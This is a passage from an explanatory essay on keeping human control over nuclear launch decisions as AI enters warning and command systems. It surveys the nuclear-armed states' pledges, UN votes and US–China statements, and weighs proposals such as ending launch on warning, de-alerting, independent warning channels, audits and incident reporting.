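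"Informing" is the most important word, because it extends the promise beyond the launch order to the assessment behind it. But "involvement" requires little, since an officer who glances at a machine's assessment and passes it on is involved.

The understanding that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 is narrower. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The president with three minutes fully meets that standard. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, and he still considered that a success by the standards of US–China arms control.

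Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made a commitment of this kind. Most of the wording below comes from the Arms Control Association. India's comes from a speech at the United Nations on 19 October 2026, which News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| State | Public position | What it covers |
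|---|---|---|
| United States | Will retain "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" (May 2026) | The order and the information behind it |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" (June 2022), and the 2022 joint paper | The weapons, the order and the information |
| France | The 2022 joint paper, which it cited again in 2026 | The order and the information |
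| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, unofficial translation) | Nuclear weapons in general |
| China | The 2024 understanding, and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" (November 2025) | The decision, and weapons in general |
| India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (October 2026) | The decision |
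| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| Israel | No known pledge | Nothing |
| North Korea | No known pledge | Nothing |

Russia's statement is a change. Schwartz and Horowitz had chosen Russia for their experiments partly because it had made no such pledge. But Russia has also opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. Russia has a point, since the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions in any of these commitments. None of the quoted pledges guarantees a leader a minimum time to decide or a second source of information.

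American law is narrower than American policy. Hays cites Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 financial year, which, according to the Arms Control Association, protects the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The section would not stop software from writing the assessment that led to an order.

The pledges also don't specify how much a single human decision can authorise. Vaddi imagines a president approving one option in a future war, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets themselves. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects people to delegate many later ones, perhaps to AI. If so, a president might have much less control over how far a nuclear war goes than over how it starts. However, the American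 pledge covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

### Votes, appeals and a new channel

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

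The United States, Britain and France had already pledged human control of nuclear decisions. We cannot tell from the vote count why they opposed the resolution, but the resolution asked for more than most of the pledges do. It covered the whole command system and described human control as an interim measure until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would put human control into practice. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

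The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), an appeal issued in Rome in July, goes further than the national pledges by calling on governments to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. It also says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch, and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, but does not define "reckless". Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that participants at the Rome meeting kept returning to the difficulty of defining meaningful human control when AI affects the information people rely on.

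After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI more generally and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's statement and the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke only of keeping AI under human control.

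Bessent's sentence is a poor basis for a rule because it assumes that the machine makes the decision and a human is somehow involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people.

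In early December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control of those weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu.

### Giving the leader more time

Ending reliance on launch on warning would help the president in the example more than any rule about AI would. If retaliation can wait until after the first explosions, officers can call the radar stations, compare the readings and find out where the software went wrong. Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, recommends in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

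The main objection is that an attacker who knows the silo missiles won't be launched on warning has more reason to try to destroy them. How much this matters depends on what else would survive. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 800 on submarines at sea, and an attack destroys 90% of those in silos. If the country waits, it can retaliate with 840 warheads, compared with 1,200 if it launches on warning. Few attackers would be deterred by 1,200 warheads but not by 840. A country with 100 warheads in silos and none at sea would have only 10 left if it waited, and its attacker might hope to stop those with missile defences.

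It is also hard to verify that a country has stopped relying on launch on warning. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see whether a president still plans to fire them on a warning, and a government could go back to its old plan in an afternoon. Even without verification, though, a country that makes this change becomes less likely to start a war over its own false alarm, whether or not its opponent does the same.

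De-alerting is easier to check because it changes the weapons themselves, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. India has sponsored a UN resolution in favour of it since 1998. The danger is a race to return to alert in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to put their warheads back, and one starts six hours before the other. For six hours it has missiles ready to fire and its opponent does not. If it could destroy the opponent's missiles in that time, it would have a strong reason to attack. Knowing this, the opponent would have a strong reason to start putting its warheads back first. Each might do so at the first sign of trouble, and each would see the other's precaution as preparation for war.

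The race matters much less if both countries keep some submarines at sea and ready to fire, because a six-hour head start on land would not prevent retaliation. De-alerting is therefore safest for countries whose forces can survive an attack, and riskiest for those that depend on missiles in known locations.

More survivable forces would help both kinds of country, because they reduce what a leader loses by waiting. The command system has to be more survivable too, so that a successor could still reach the submarines if the president were killed.

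Survivability is expensive, and it makes arms control harder because weapons an attacker cannot find are also hard for inspectors to count. It may not last, either. Shanahan considers AI that could reliably locate submarines and mobile launchers especially destabilising. Extra submarines also shorten the other side's decision time unless they stay far from its coast.

### Giving the leader better information

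An independent warning channel could be a small team that sees the sensor readings but not the software's conclusion, and gives its own view first. The team might still be wrong, but it would not be repeating the software's mistake. Shanahan proposes the simpler step of having national security leaders require their staff to disclose any use of generative AI, such as a language model, in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who is told that a model drafted a summary would at least know what to ask about.

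A second channel takes time to use, and it may disagree with the first. If the software reports an attack and the team says the radars show nothing, the president should wait if there is time. Otherwise, the president must choose between the two reports in the final minute, so this proposal works best alongside one that gives the leader more time. The team also adds little if it relies on the same faulty satellite as the software.

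The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, recommends testing people and software together rather than the software alone. For example, instructors could make the software wrong in one exercise out of ten and record how often the officers notice. A program that is right 99% of the time may still be dangerous if officers catch none of its errors. Exercises are less convincing as tests of the last step, the president's decision, because presidents rarely have much practice and everyone knows that no missiles will fly.

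In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their safeguards. This could show outsiders whether officers actually have a second source of evidence. But a useful audit has to describe weaknesses, which an enemy could exploit. Vaddi says each country keeps its military use of AI a closely guarded secret. Software also changes faster than anything arms inspectors are used to, so officers might be using a different version in April from the one an auditor approved in March.

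Auditors with security clearance from their own government could avoid the first problem. They would make their country's system safer, but its opponent would have little reason to believe it was safer.

### Barriers and incident reports

Kimball also wants technical "firebreaks" that stop AI from causing nuclear use or escalation without human approval. He would keep AI warning software physically disconnected from the launch system and bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Federation uses the same word for a procurement rule. For example, a program the military approved for maintenance should not gradually move into planning or warning without new tests and permission.

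Physically separating warning software from launch equipment protects the leader's authority to refuse better than a promise does. It would not help the president in the example, because the faulty assessment reaches the launch system through a person. Critics can object that any extra barrier might block a genuine order to retaliate. This is a good objection to a lock on the president's own communications, but the separation does not affect those.

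Barriers against escalation in general are harder to design. A program choosing targets in a conventional war may have no data showing that a radar on its list also warns of nuclear attack. A rival also could not confirm that the barriers existed without examining some of a country's most secret equipment.

The US–China incident channel could provide information that neither side's software has. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

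That is the kind of incident a government would be most reluctant to report, because admitting that a fault has disabled part of its command system would also tell an opponent that retaliation might fail. The opponent would also have reason to doubt the report, since an attacker might claim to have had an accident. Reports would be easier to believe if the two governments had exchanged many minor ones in calmer times, and if each report included details the other side could check, such as the number and direction of the missiles.

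A treaty could combine several of these measures, but Shanahan thinks formal agreements barring AI from launch decisions are unlikely any time soon. Participants in the Federation's meeting doubted that governments could copy the arrangements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They preferred to start with smaller agreements on definitions, testing and especially dangerous uses.

### Whether human judgment deserves the protection

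All these proposals protect human judgment, but that judgment may be poor. Leaders get angry, gamble to avoid losses and misread their opponents. In Weiner and Kütt's simulation, two-thirds of the participants launched on a doubtful warning. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said he was not sure how much better he felt knowing a human would make the final decision. Kimball himself worries about irrational behaviour by the few people who can order a nuclear launch. Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work, though he still wants people to decide on nuclear use.

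Some of this evidence supports giving people better conditions for deciding. The participants in the simulation lacked most of what human control requires, so their choices are weak evidence of how people would decide with a day and a second source. But more time would not fix every problem. A leader who wants revenge may want it just as much the next morning, and can have all four kinds of control and still order a massacre. Requiring a second official's consent would be a better safeguard against that leader, although getting it would take some of the available time.

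People are fallible, but a machine would not necessarily do better. Nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to test it on, and a fault in the software would appear everywhere the military had installed it. People also tend to be slow, but one panellist at the Federation's meeting argued that slowness can prevent escalation because it gives diplomats time to talk.

Software might still be useful as a check on the leader. Suppose a president would wrongly launch on 10% of serious false alarms, and a program would wrongly confirm 10% of them. If a launch required both to agree, and their errors were unrelated, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to 1%. If the president accepted the program's wrong answers 80% of the time, the chance would be 8%. In a real attack, if each would independently approve retaliation 90% of the time, both would approve about 81% of the time, far above the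 roughly 1% chance of retaliation that can be enough to deter.

Under this arrangement, the president could still refuse to launch but could no longer launch alone. It would also let an enemy block retaliation by hacking the program. A government could reduce that danger by letting the program delay an order for a further check, but not cancel it. The delay would matter little to a country with submarines at sea, but a country with only silo missiles could lose most of its arsenal while it waited.
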